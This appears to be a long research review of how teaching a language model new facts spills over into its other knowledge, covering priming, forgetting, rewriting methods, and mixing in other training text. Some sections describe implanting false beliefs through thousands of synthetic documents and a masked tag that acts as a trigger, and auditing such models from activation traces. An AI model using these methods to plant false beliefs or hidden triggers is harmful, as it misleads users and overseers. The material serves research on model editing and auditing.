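Changing the wording reduced the drop by 11 to 12 points, while changing the meaning reduced it by 1 or 2. Dang and colleagues conclude that the damage spreads mainly through shared wording. But the comparison is somewhat lopsided because the experiment barely changes the topic. A question about even numbers is still very close in meaning to one about odd numbers, and all the variants in a group ask about the same attribute. The last row may also be mostly noise, since the paper's task-by-task scores show an average change close to zero for other reasoning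 questions about the same attribute.

Shared wording alone is not enough to cause damage. In the experiments on invented places, which Kaplan and colleagues describe in terms of semantic overlap, every question was worded "Which country is X located in?", and the identifiers still did almost no harm. Similar names alone aren't enough either, because all the people in Biography-Reasoning have ordinary-looking names, and the damage was small when the wording differed. These results, which at first seem to conflict, make sense if the key that retrieves a fact represents the whole context, so that an update spreads furthest when the subject and the wording are both similar.

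It's less clear that either study separates the effect of meaning from that of spelling. An invented name like Bergadena looks like a place name and also shares pieces of spelling with the names of real cities, so replacing its tokens with pieces of identifiers reduced both kinds of similarity. A cleaner test would use names that look like town names but share no tokens with real ones.

The attention account explains the identifier results less well. If learning new facts generally caused a model to disregard the subject of a question, training on a million identifiers should have had that effect too, and the model should have done worse on real cities. Perhaps the model has to keep attending to an identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee because nothing else distinguishes it from the others. The known facts in the training mix may also have kept the model's attention on real names. Neither group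 tested these possibilities.

This is a reason to examine the thematic prefixes more closely when a model learns a single fact. "The color of sand typically is" shares both a theme and the words "the color" with the text about joy. An opening such as "Sand on a beach usually looks" calls for a color without using the word. If priming were much weaker after such openings, the priming score would partly reflect the wording of the test sentences.

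### A push shared by all old facts

So far, the damage has depended on how similar an old fact is to a new one, but new facts can also push all the old ones in a common direction. To study this, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, also used invented biographies, but controlled which answers the new facts could have. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace, into two halves and trained a small model from scratch on two groups of 2,000 people, with each group's answers drawn from a different half. Then they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

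The second group's facts were mostly intact at first. Recall for the first group fell from nearly 100 percent to 53 percent, rose to 93 percent as training continued, and then declined slowly to 75 percent. The model saw only the new people during this time, so the knowledge behind the recovery must have survived the initial drop.

A toy case shows what causes the collapse. Suppose there are only four possible birthplaces. Lyon and Turin are in the first half, and Boston and Denver are in the second. For an unfamiliar person, the model gives each city a probability of 0.25. It then trains on two new people, one born in Boston and one in Denver.

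| City | Push from the Boston fact | Push from the Denver fact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Denver | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Lyon | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Turin | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The disagreement between the two facts cancels in the average. What remains favors both new answers over both old ones, and it doesn't distinguish Boston from Denver or Lyon from Turin. The full process then has five steps:

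1. All birthplace questions look partly alike to the network, so their keys share a component. An update for one person therefore reaches everyone else's facts as well.
2. The parts of the updates that differ between new facts largely cancel, and the common part adds up. To a good approximation, every old hidden representation moves by the same amount in the same direction: the average push from the new facts times the share that the keys have in common.
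3. This common shift raises the new answers everywhere. A person born in Lyon now seems to come from Boston or Denver. But Lyon still beats Turin, so the old fact is hidden and not erased.
4. As the model learns the new people individually, the shift gets in its way. The network contains normalization layers, which rescale each representation to a fixed length, so a large shared part leaves less room for what is specific to each person. Training then withdraws most of the shift, and the old facts return.
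5. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating throughout. Nothing reverses these, and they cause the slow decline at the end.

The measurements support this account well. When recall was lowest, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers of their own half for 97 percent of the first group's facts. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the logit change, recall at that point rose from 53 to 99 percent. In a simpler model without normalization, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

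The slow decline in that simpler model is also linked to priming. When the model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. So the lasting damage depends on similarity, as in the experiments with invented places, while the temporary damage affects nearly everything whose answer is outside the favored group.

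Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87 percent of 422 old facts. They fine-tuned it on either invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, or real products whose manufacturers it didn't know. To see whether a common shift caused the losses, they removed the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix.

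| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled (percent) | Old facts recalled without the strongest direction (percent) | New facts recalled before removal (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 |

Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect, so much of the damage clearly comes from the strongest direction. With invented people, the old facts partly recovered as training went on, but with real products they never did. The researchers suggest that the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, as a car model is a clue to a carmaker, so a shift common to all the products stays useful and training does not reverse it. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because they tested only one pretrained model and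 the two sets of facts differ in other ways.

### What this implies for one repeated fact

None of these experiments used a single fact, so the following is an inference. With only one new fact, nothing cancels out, so the average push is that fact's own push. In the toy case, it would favor Boston over Denver as well as over Lyon and Turin. For the text about joy, the shared part of the update would favor "vermilion" itself rather than colors in general. This is the same leak as the one from key overlap, since the shared component of the keys is one source of their overlap.

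A dramatic collapse in the model's recall of old facts seems unlikely. Recall stayed above 90 percent throughout when the model was trained on only 125 or 250 new people instead of 500. A single fact is also quick to learn, and the training updates shrink once the model has learned it. A small increase in the probability of "vermilion" can still produce a high priming score, because the word starts with such a low probability after most prefixes.

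The recovery probably wouldn't happen either. In the experiments with invented people, training removed the shift because it made the new answers harder to tell apart. When there is only one new fact, there are no other new answers to confuse it with, so a shift toward "vermilion" never interferes with learning it. The products were similar, in that their shift also stayed useful. The readout matrix adds to the problem. In the simpler model, it raised the new answers for all the old facts at once, and this increase stopped once the model had learned the new facts but never reversed.

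We should expect priming from one repeated fact to level off once the model has learned the text, rather than fade with further repetition. Continuing an Outlandish run for several hundred steps would test this. The seven other examples in each batch complicate the prediction, because any that contain color words would counteract the priming of "vermilion".

### Damage to unrelated skills

An update can change how a model writes as well as what it says about particular subjects. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) wrote 30 facts from CounterFact into Qwen3-4B one after another, taking 20 gradient steps on each and never resetting the weights. Saka tested the model before and after on 200 school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark.

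The score fell from 0.865 to 0.485, mostly because of missing formatting. The scoring requires a marker before the final answer, and the model left it out in 94 of the 200 solutions. A more lenient score, which accepts other formats, fell from 0.86 to 0.72, so Saka attributes 24 of the 38 lost points to format and 14 to reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score barely changed (0.715 before and 0.722 after), perhaps because choosing an option doesn't require the model to write anything.

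Despite the damage, the model learned rather little. After Saka wrote in all 30 facts, it answered 23 percent of reworded questions about them correctly, compared with 50 percent after one fact alone. With a learning rate one fifth as high, it answered 10 percent correctly, and its mathematics score still fell by 36 points.

Saka doesn't report a mathematics score after a single fact. Dividing the 38-point loss by 30 facts isn't a safe way to estimate the effect, because the damage at the lower learning rate was far from proportional to what the model had learned. That division would give a loss of a little over one point, which 200 questions couldn't reliably detect. The procedure was also much harsher than ordinary training on a document, since it used bare statements of fact with no other text among them. One repeated sentence could plausibly cause a small loss of formatting, but large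 damage seems unlikely in a batch with seven ordinary examples.

Recall of the facts themselves also depended on format. In a test of 100 facts on the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the model answered 78 percent of reworded questions correctly in the plain question-and-answer layout used in training. With the same weights, it answered only 30 percent correctly when the questions were chat messages. Priming might also weaken between the two formats, in which case tests with bare sentence openings would overstate the priming a chat user sees.

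### Beliefs near an implanted falsehood

Training a model on a falsehood may also change its answers about claims that would follow from that falsehood. One small experiment on Llama 3 models tested this with three falsehoods: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematical results that depend on where a person is. Each falsehood is closer in content to a single fact, but it appeared in 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents.

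The researcher used a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones and treated its output as the model's degree of belief. The related statements were 20 claims that each falsehood would make more likely, for example, that school science curricula had changed in 2025.

| Falsehood | Model size | Change in belief in the falsehood | Change in belief in related statements |
|---|---|---|---|
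| Cake baking | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Cake baking | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, belief in the related statements rose each time, but unrelated statements also shifted. In the larger model, unrelated statements shifted less, and the falsehood clearly spread to related statements only for mathematics. The dwarf planet case provides little evidence either way because both models gave it a probability of at least 0.85 before training.

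Some of these changes are desirable generalization rather than spillover, since a new planet would be a reason to revise a curriculum. The smaller model seems to have shown both at once, which suggests that it is hard to separate them, at least at that size.

Training on the falsehoods also weakened the distinction between plainly true and plainly false statements. In the larger model, the gap between the average probabilities for the two groups shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on correct mathematics solutions narrowed it to 0.75, so falsehood can't be the only cause. A change of subject or style may account for part of the effect, and a single injected text would involve much less of either change.

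## Rewriting the fact to reduce the spread

If an improbable keyword causes priming, then rewording the text to make the keyword easier to predict should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tried this with stepping-stone rewriting, which puts related words before the keyword. They wanted to find a remedy and to test whether the correlation between keyword probability and priming is causal.

### Dividing the surprise among several words

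The method first checks for keywords to which the model gives a very low probability. Sun and colleagues then had Gemini rewrite the passage less tersely, keeping the same facts. They instructed it to lead up to the keyword with explanations, use a closely related word first, and save the keyword for the end.

One Outlandish text describes a friend's book of nonsensical claims, including that "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". In the rewritten version, the banana has "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion" instead of its usual yellow. Only a few color names make sense after "bright red-orange", so "vermilion" is much easier to predict.

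Some of the surprise now comes from the other words. The table shows this with invented probabilities. The last column reuses the assumption from the earlier account of accumulation that training raises each word's probability to 0.5 in its own text and that 40 percent of the gain in log-odds carries over to other contexts.

| Text | Word | Probability before training | Surprise | Factor elsewhere |
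|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | vermilion | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 100 |
| Rewritten | bright | 0.02 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Rewritten | red-orange | 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Rewritten | vermilion | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

In this example, the three surprises in the rewrite add up to the original 11.5. A real rewrite can have a higher or lower total, since it is a different text.

"Vermilion" becomes about three times as likely in other contexts, instead of a hundred times, which is the goal of the method. But "bright" and "red-orange" also become more likely, and multiplying the increases for all three words gives almost a hundred. If spillover works this way, the rewrite mostly divides it among several words. The priming score measures only the keyword, so a model that began to describe sand as red-orange would count as a success.

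The new spillover could even be easier to notice. "Vermilion" could still be rare after a hundredfold rise, while a common word like "bright" might already have a probability of 1 percent after a phrase about color, and a 4.7-fold rise would bring it to nearly 5 percent.

Rewriting also changes which words the keyword competes with. In the original text, the model presumably expects "yellow", so training on the keyword mostly lowers the probability of the banana's real color, which is a confident conflict. The rewrite rules out yellow before the keyword, leaving words such as "scarlet" or "coral" as the likely alternatives to "vermilion". The false part of the claim now comes earlier, at "red-orange", and the last step is close to true because vermilion is a bright red-orange.

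### The test on the texts that primed most

Sun and colleagues applied the method to the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword. The keyword was much less surprising in the rewritten texts. The median priming score fell by about 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b.

A 75 percent fall takes a priming score of 4 down to 1, which means no priming, but it takes a score of 100 down to 25, which is still a lot.

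Judging by the memorization score, the models also still learned the original texts. The keyword starts out fairly likely in the rewritten text, so a score measured there could not rise much. A score that stays large therefore suggests that the learning carried over to the original wording, though it doesn't show that the model could answer a question about bananas.

The paper contradicts itself on how many keywords this test covered. The main text reports four texts for each of the twelve keywords, or 48 in total. The appendix on training lists the same experiment, for all three models, among those that used only four keywords, which would make 16 texts at four per keyword. Both statements remain in the published conference version. The test could have used 48 texts and only four keywords if Sun and colleagues took twelve texts from each, but neither passage describes this. Four keywords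 is the safer assumption because the appendix goes through the experiments one by one. The result would then rest on one keyword from each theme.

Some of the 75 percent reduction probably comes from choosing the strongest primers. A text can have an extreme score partly because of its exact wording or chance in the training run. Almost any change to such a text would tend to bring its score closer to the average, even a change that didn't make the text less surprising.

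The researchers also tested two other kinds of rewriting. For plain rewrites, Gemini reworded the text while keeping its style and content, and the researchers then shuffled the sentences. Earlier work had found that this kind of variation helps models learn facts. For added consequences, Gemini wrote what would follow if the story were true, on the theory that priming happens because the model fails to work out what the new fact implies. In the smaller PaLM 2 model, both methods reduced priming less than stepping stones did. If all three methods started from the same extreme texts, this difference is better evidence that stepping stones work than the drop in priming alone.

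The published versions of the banana text show how the methods differ:

| Version | Length in words | Words just before "vermilion" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | "a ripe banana is" |
| Stepping-stone rewrite | 32 | "more accurately described as" |
| Plain rewrite | 16 | "dominant hue is" |
| Added consequences | 50 | "true hue being, in fact," |

Neither the plain rewrite nor the version with consequences mentions a color close to vermilion, so the keyword probably remained very surprising in both. We would expect their weaker effect if keyword probability matters. Length can't explain the pattern in this example, because the stepping-stone version is about as long as the original and the version with consequences is the longest.

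### What the experiment proves about surprise

Sun and colleagues call the experiment a successful intervention and a strong test of their idea. It supports a causal role for keyword probability, because they changed the text in a way that should reduce priming if surprise causes it, and priming fell in all three model families. A correlation across existing texts alone couldn't have shown a causal role.

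Rewriting changes more than the keyword's probability. The model also trains on new words, such as "red-orange", whose gradients change the weights. The words right before the keyword are different, so its context may be less similar to the thematic prefixes. Most rewrites are probably longer than their originals, because the instructions asked for less terse text. If the training code averages the loss over each text, a longer text gives the keyword a smaller share of the update. Any of these changes could reduce priming on its own.

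A set of closely matched sentences could separate these explanations:

| Sentence | Is "vermilion" surprising? |
|---|---|
| The color of a ripe banana is a bright red-orange, which is vermilion. | Less so |
| The color of a ripe banana is a pale blue-green, which is vermilion. | Yes |
| The color of a ripe banana is vermilion, which is a bright red-orange. | Yes |

The red-orange and blue-green sentences at the top have the same length and structure, with the keyword in the same place. If the blue-green sentence primes "vermilion" much more, the keyword's probability is very likely the reason. The blue-green sentence is a bit incoherent, but so is much of Outlandish.

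The sentence with "vermilion" first has the same words as the red-orange one at the top, in a different order. Comparing the two would show whether rewriting moves the spillover to other words. If it does, each color word should spread more when the sentence introduces it first.

Researchers could also train on a stepping-stone text but compute the loss only on the keyword. The related words would still make "vermilion" easier to predict, but the model wouldn't learn to predict those words. If priming stayed low, updates on the other words couldn't explain the low priming.

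Surprise as the cause of priming can also be tested without new training, because Sun and colleagues measured both keyword probability and priming for the rewritten texts. If surprise is the cause, priming should fall most in the texts whose keyword became much easier to predict, and little in those where the keyword's probability barely changed.

Even if the causal claim holds, the method suits some facts better than others. A text can lead up to "vermilion" with near-synonyms, and to "Tajikistan" with "a mountainous country in Central Asia". It's harder to see what would lead up to a date, a phone number or the name of an unknown person. The original sentence already gives the first digits of a number before the last ones, so doing that in a rewrite would add nothing.

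### Repeating one sentence or varying it

Besides using a stepping-stone rewrite, a developer can change how many different wordings of a fact the model reads. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared the two extremes. They wrote twenty invented facts, one after another, into Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights. One of these facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.

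The model learned each fact through LoRA training, and the added weights were merged into it before training on the next fact. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in some scenario, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

They then asked questions that had not appeared in training, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, that the cold would melt the vessel. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question.

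When a model was trained on repeated statements of a single fact, its lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than its strict accuracy. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. The model trained on repeated statements could often recite the fact but not use it. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve its performance on questions that required using the fact.

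The difference was much larger after the model had trained on all twenty facts. By the strict standard, it correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts when trained on repeated statements, and 46 percent when trained on varied examples. Results were similar for a second set of invented facts, with 2.9 percent correct for repeated statements and 36.8 percent for varied examples.

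These figures don't show whether varied examples make a fact harder to overwrite or make later facts less damaging to it. O'Neill and colleagues separated these effects by training the model on one original fact and then ten others, choosing the type of training independently for the original fact and the later ones. They repeated this with 24 original facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after all the training, in percent.

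| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

The wording of the original fact made no clear difference, but varying the wording of the later facts raised accuracy by about 38 points. So how a developer presents a new fact affects how well the model can still use the facts it learned before.

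The wrong answers look a lot like priming. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts about invented things where the model trained on repeated statements got every question wrong. About 69 percent of those wrong answers (225 of 327) contained content from a fact the model had learned later about a different invented thing. With varied examples the share was 1 percent, but only three cases met the same standard of complete failure, so that figure is weak evidence. Both figures cover only the facts on which the model did worst, so they don't measure the general rate of spillover.

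The older facts had not disappeared from the weights. In 54 cases where repeated statements left the model unable to answer any question about a fact, the researchers compared the log probability of the fact's statement before training on it, right after, and at the end. Typically about 69 percent of the original gain remained (the match with the share of wrong answers is a coincidence). For example, if training had raised the log probability by 10, 6.9 would be left, and the statement would still be about a thousand times more likely than in the original model.

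This resembles the collapse that Palit and colleagues observed with invented biographies, where a bias toward new answers hid old ones that the model still ranked well. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they measured the likelihood of only one statement per fact and did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

### Why variety might limit the damage

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that varied examples may preserve older facts better than a repeated sentence partly because they change the weights less. In their experiments, 24 steps on a repeated sentence changed the weights more overall than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting.

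Varying the wording of a fact may reduce the spread because of how gradients add up. Each pass over the same sentence pushes the weights in much the same direction, including the parts of the push that depend on its exact wording. With different wordings, those parts point in different directions and partly cancel, while the part that concerns the fact keeps adding up. With less wording-specific change, the update should affect fewer unrelated questions that happen to share the wording. This explanation is an inference, and a fair test would compare training on repeated and varied wording at equal total weight change.

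Varied examples still did considerable harm. After training on twenty facts written this way, the model averaged 62.3 percent on a set of 100 general questions, down from 81.0 percent. It also got worse at answering questions about a new invented fact placed in the prompt, with strict accuracy falling from 83.3 to 73.9 percent. Some of the facts that seemed forgotten may therefore have been missed because the model had become worse at answering questions in general.

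The result also affects the interpretation of the Outlandish experiments. Sun and colleagues repeated each text word for word, which is closer to the repeated statements than to the varied examples. A model trained on 20 different wordings of the claim about joy and vermilion might show less priming. It might also show more, since every wording would contain the same keyword in a different context. O'Neill and colleagues tested questions about other invented facts but didn't measure whether a keyword became more likely after unrelated sentence openings.

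### Letting the fact reach other wordings

A fact that had no effect outside its own sentence would cause no priming, but would also be useless. A good presentation has to let the model use the fact wherever it applies, which doesn't happen automatically. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M, a small model, the capitals of 1,000 invented countries in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." The paper's results therefore come from training on many facts rather than one.

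The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly for 99.5 percent of the countries tested. Replacing "is" with a colon reduced this to 2.4 percent. When the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the model never gave the right capital, and training it four times as long didn't help.

A second model first learned 1,000 other capitals in five forms, including questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B." It then received the same training on the new capitals as the first model. It answered 97.7 percent of the list requests correctly, although neither stage of training had used that form. It had learned how to respond to such requests before it learned the new capitals.

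The difference between the models lies largely in what Jang and colleagues call the context state, the hidden representation immediately before the answer. When they replaced the context state of the model that failed on list requests with the one from "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the original sentence from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. The failing model therefore had the fact in its weights but could use it only from a suitable context state.

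The researchers then intervened during learning instead. They trained the model on the same sentences as before, but shifted its context state toward the state that a different form of request produces. After training, they tested the model without the shift. The table gives percent accuracy on "The capital of X:" or its equivalent for birth years, a form they had not used to calculate the shift.

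| Model | Facts | No shift | Random shift | Shift toward another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Capitals | 2.4 | 10.0 | 94.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Capitals | 26.6 | 33.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Capitals | 48.2 | 72.2 | 99.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Birth years | 24.6 | 44.5 | 98.3 |

So the state a model is in when it learns a fact helps determine where it can retrieve that fact later. This fits the associative-memory account, in which an update affects other contexts in proportion to how much their keys overlap with its own. Shifting the context state seems to store the fact under a key closer to those of other requests. Even a random shift helped, especially in Qwen, perhaps for the same reason that varying the wording helps.

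Jang and colleagues also found that the last few words before the answer matter most. They tested sixteen forms of request on a model that had learned the facts only as statements. Accuracy was 2 percent when the request repeated only the last word of the training sentence's opening before the answer, and 97 percent when it repeated the last four. Adding thirty tokens of unrelated text at the start of the request did not change which forms worked.

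This raises another doubt about stepping-stone rewriting. In the original banana text, "vermilion" comes right after "is", and thematic prefixes such as "The color of polluted water is" end in the same word. The rewrite has "described as" there instead, so priming may have fallen partly because the training text no longer matched the test prefixes. The intact memorization score counts against this, since the keyword also became more likely after the original wording, which ends in "is". Testing prefixes such as "The color of sand is best described as" would show whether the rewrite had moved the priming to sentences with that ending.

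In the capitals experiment, the models retrieved facts through new forms without mixing them up, since an answer counted only if it was the right capital for that country. But a model that learns a single claim about bananas doesn't have to tell subjects apart, so after the same shift it might produce "vermilion" for sand as readily as for a reworded question about bananas. To test this, researchers would have to apply the shift to one injected fact, then measure both the priming score and the model's answers to reworded questions about that fact.

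## Mixing the fact with other training material

A developer can also keep the wording of a fact and change the training material around it. Sun and colleagues did this to some extent by mixing the injected text with ordinary examples, and the models still showed priming. Most of the research on whether more or better-chosen material would help comes from experiments that don't measure priming. These experiments teach a model either one false fact through thousands of documents or many new facts at once.

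### One false fact in 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote thousands of documents consistent with the description, and revised them. One of the 24 false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

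The standard recipe uses 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens on a single subject. An Outlandish text is a short passage that the model sees a few dozen times. Both methods teach one fact, but training on the documents changes the model far more, so it probably has larger side effects.

It also teaches the fact thoroughly. Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study, used the false temperature when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. When Slocum and colleagues had another model argue against its false facts, it kept most of them. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up less well. The model's probability of giving the false answer before training predicted much of this variation (r² was near 0.6 on most tests). A surprising fact may therefore be harder to teach as well as more likely to spread, although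 this study didn't measure priming.

The training also made models more likely to bring up the implanted fact when it wasn't relevant, a tendency called salience. For example, a model that had learned a false story about a drug for ALS, a nerve disease, could mention the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy.

### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked inside models trained in this way. They compared each model's activations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces at every token, before and after training:

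1. Run 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original model and the trained one.
2. Record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the original activations from the trained ones, and average over all the texts, separately for each position.

d(j) = average over texts of [ h_trained(j) − h_original(j) ]

Here h(j) is the activation at position j. If training had changed only how the model handles baking, d(j) would contain little about cakes, because hardly any of the web texts are about them. To find out what d(j) did contain, Minder and colleagues inserted it into a prompt that normally makes a model repeat a word, and looked at which words the model produced. They also steered the model by adding a multiple of d(j) to its activations while it answered ordinary requests.

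Both methods revealed the subject of the training. After the small model Gemma 3 1B was trained on the cake documents, its most likely word was "Culinary". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer started with "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Across all the models, a language model graded between 20 and 80 percent of the top twenty words as relevant to the training material.

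An automated investigator built on GPT-5 used these traces to identify the general subject of the training for 91 percent of 33 models. It received the words and the steered answers and could put five further prompts to the models. Without the traces, it identified the subject for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, and the rest had trained on other narrow material, such as bad medical advice. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

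Steering exaggerates the effect because it adds more of the difference to a model that already contains it. It shows what kind of change training made, but not how much that change affects normal output.

### What happens without the trace

To measure the effect on normal predictions, Minder and colleagues removed the trace while the trained model processed text:

h_new = h_trained − d × [ d · (h_trained − h_original) ] / (d · d)

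The dot products measure how far training moved an activation in the direction d. The formula undoes that movement and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers then checked how the loss changed on the fact documents and on ordinary web text.

When the researchers replaced activations along the trace's direction, the loss on the fact documents rose in all three models, so the trace had been helping with those predictions. The loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen3 1.7B and in a small Llama 3.2 model, so the trace had been making those predictions worse. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but it rose about as much when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions, probably because training had changed this model so much that any such replacement disrupted it.

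Minder and colleagues conclude that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject on every input. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found with invented biographies.

### Adding ordinary text

If the trace comes from training on only one subject, adding ordinary text should weaken it, because constantly representing cakes makes that text harder to predict. Minder and colleagues added between 4,000 and 80,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, to the same 40,000 fact documents, so the model saw the fact equally often in every mix.

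Even the smallest addition, one ordinary document for every ten about the fact, reduced the traces markedly. The three models then differed:

- In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the level of an untrained comparison at this ratio. But the model also learned the false facts less firmly, and it paid a higher price than the other two.
- In Qwen3 1.7B, the traces weakened steadily as the researchers added more text, although some related words remained at every ratio.
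- In Gemma 3 1B, they also weakened steadily, with a smaller loss of belief than in Llama.

With equal amounts of ordinary text and fact documents, the automated investigator could on average identify only the general subject. With twice as much ordinary text as fact documents, steering had almost no effect in any of the models.

It is a bit surprising that so little ordinary text makes a difference. Suppose that "cake" makes up 5 percent of the words in the fact documents and 0.01 percent of the words elsewhere. Suppose also that a model could learn only one probability for "cake", which it would have to use in every context. The best choice would be the average frequency over the whole mix:

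| Ordinary documents for every ten fact documents | Best single probability of "cake" (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.7 |

If the added text only diluted an average, one ordinary document in eleven would lower the probability by only a tenth. The traces fell by much more, so the added text probably also trains the model to distinguish the two kinds of text. A model that predicts "cake" often in baking documents and rarely elsewhere has a lower loss than any model that gives it the same probability everywhere. When every document is about baking, learning this distinction doesn't lower the loss.

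Training on fewer fact documents also reduced the traces, but the model learned the fact less firmly. Minder and colleagues tried blocking the unwanted concept inside the network during fine-tuning, with only limited success.

### How often the fact comes up

The traces are internal and don't show what a user would notice, which Slocum and colleagues measured by asking three kinds of questions. For the false story about the ALS drug, a closely related question asked how regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and a distant one asked about careers in healthcare policy. The third kind was unrelated but contained words that might trigger the fact, such as a request for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. An answer counted as spillover if it mentioned the drug or the vote on its approval, whether or not it repeated the falsehood.

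Models trained only on the fact documents mentioned the subject much more often than the original model did, including in answers where it didn't belong. The table shows how the main remedies changed this.

| Training material | Unprompted mentions | Belief in the false fact |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 fact documents | Much more frequent than in the original model | High |
| The same, plus 40,000 web documents | Fewer | Little changed |
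| The same, plus web documents and a masked tag | Fewer still, but somewhat above the original model | Little changed |
| 8,000 fact documents | Far fewer than with 40,000 | Lower |

The tag is a short, fixed marker at the start of every fact document. Masking means leaving the tag out of the loss, so that the model reads it but doesn't learn to produce it. Slocum and colleagues describe the tag as a trigger, meaning that the model learns the content of the documents but learns to bring it up only after the tag. Users never type the tag, so the model rarely brings up the content in conversations with them.

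The tag probably works because it marks from the start which documents are about the drug. Without tags, the model has no information at the first word about which kind of document will follow. If half the training documents are about the drug, training favors predicting the drug at that point. When every fact document has a tag, untagged text is always ordinary web text, so training no longer favors predicting the drug there.

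Slocum and colleagues tested the parts of this remedy separately. When they used the tag without the web documents, the fact came up more often than when they used both, which makes sense because every text the model saw then had the tag. When they kept the web documents but also trained the model to predict the tag, its belief in the fact weakened, especially on questions about the fact's consequences. It isn't obvious why training on a few extra tokens per document would have this effect.

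In a small Qwen 3 model, a very large penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on web text reduced unprompted mentions of the fact with little loss of belief in it. The penalty worked less well than the tag.

Another test helps explain why the fact comes up. The researchers told models that they had recently been trained on some false information and asked them to guess what it was. Models sometimes named the implanted fact, and they did so at a similar rate when the researchers instead described the information as true. If the models had recognized the fact as false, the rates should have differed. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the fact comes up because it is salient, regardless of whether it seems true. When training included both web documents and the tag, models could hardly identify the fact in either version of the test.

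Models still often stated the implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the models had probably learned to associate these words with the fact. A tag at the start of each document doesn't prevent such associations. Developers who generate documents about a new fact should check them for overused words and phrases.

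### Known facts at the end of training

Web text is easy to get, but most of it is unrelated to the fact. Dang and colleagues tried more closely related material with KnownPatch, a method that ends training with a small number of facts the model has already learned. They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with their dataset of invented people.

One experiment simulated a bad case by using only unknown facts in the training data before the patch. It then added known facts at ratios of 5, 10 and 20 percent and compared the results with two other models. One was trained on known and unknown facts in random order. The other was trained only on known facts and served as the upper limit.

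With 5 percent known facts at the end, the model regained much of the accuracy it had lost on old facts about the invented people. With 20 percent, it came very close to the upper limit. On real-world questions, 5 percent nearly reached that limit and 20 percent exceeded it. Placing the known facts at the end beat random order at every ratio, so their timing matters as well as their presence.

The patch and the test involve different people, so the patch doesn't work by teaching the model the test answers again. When Dang and colleagues left one type of fact, such as birth years, out of the patch, accuracy on old facts of that type still improved considerably. The model's attention to people's names also recovered, which fits the mechanism they propose.

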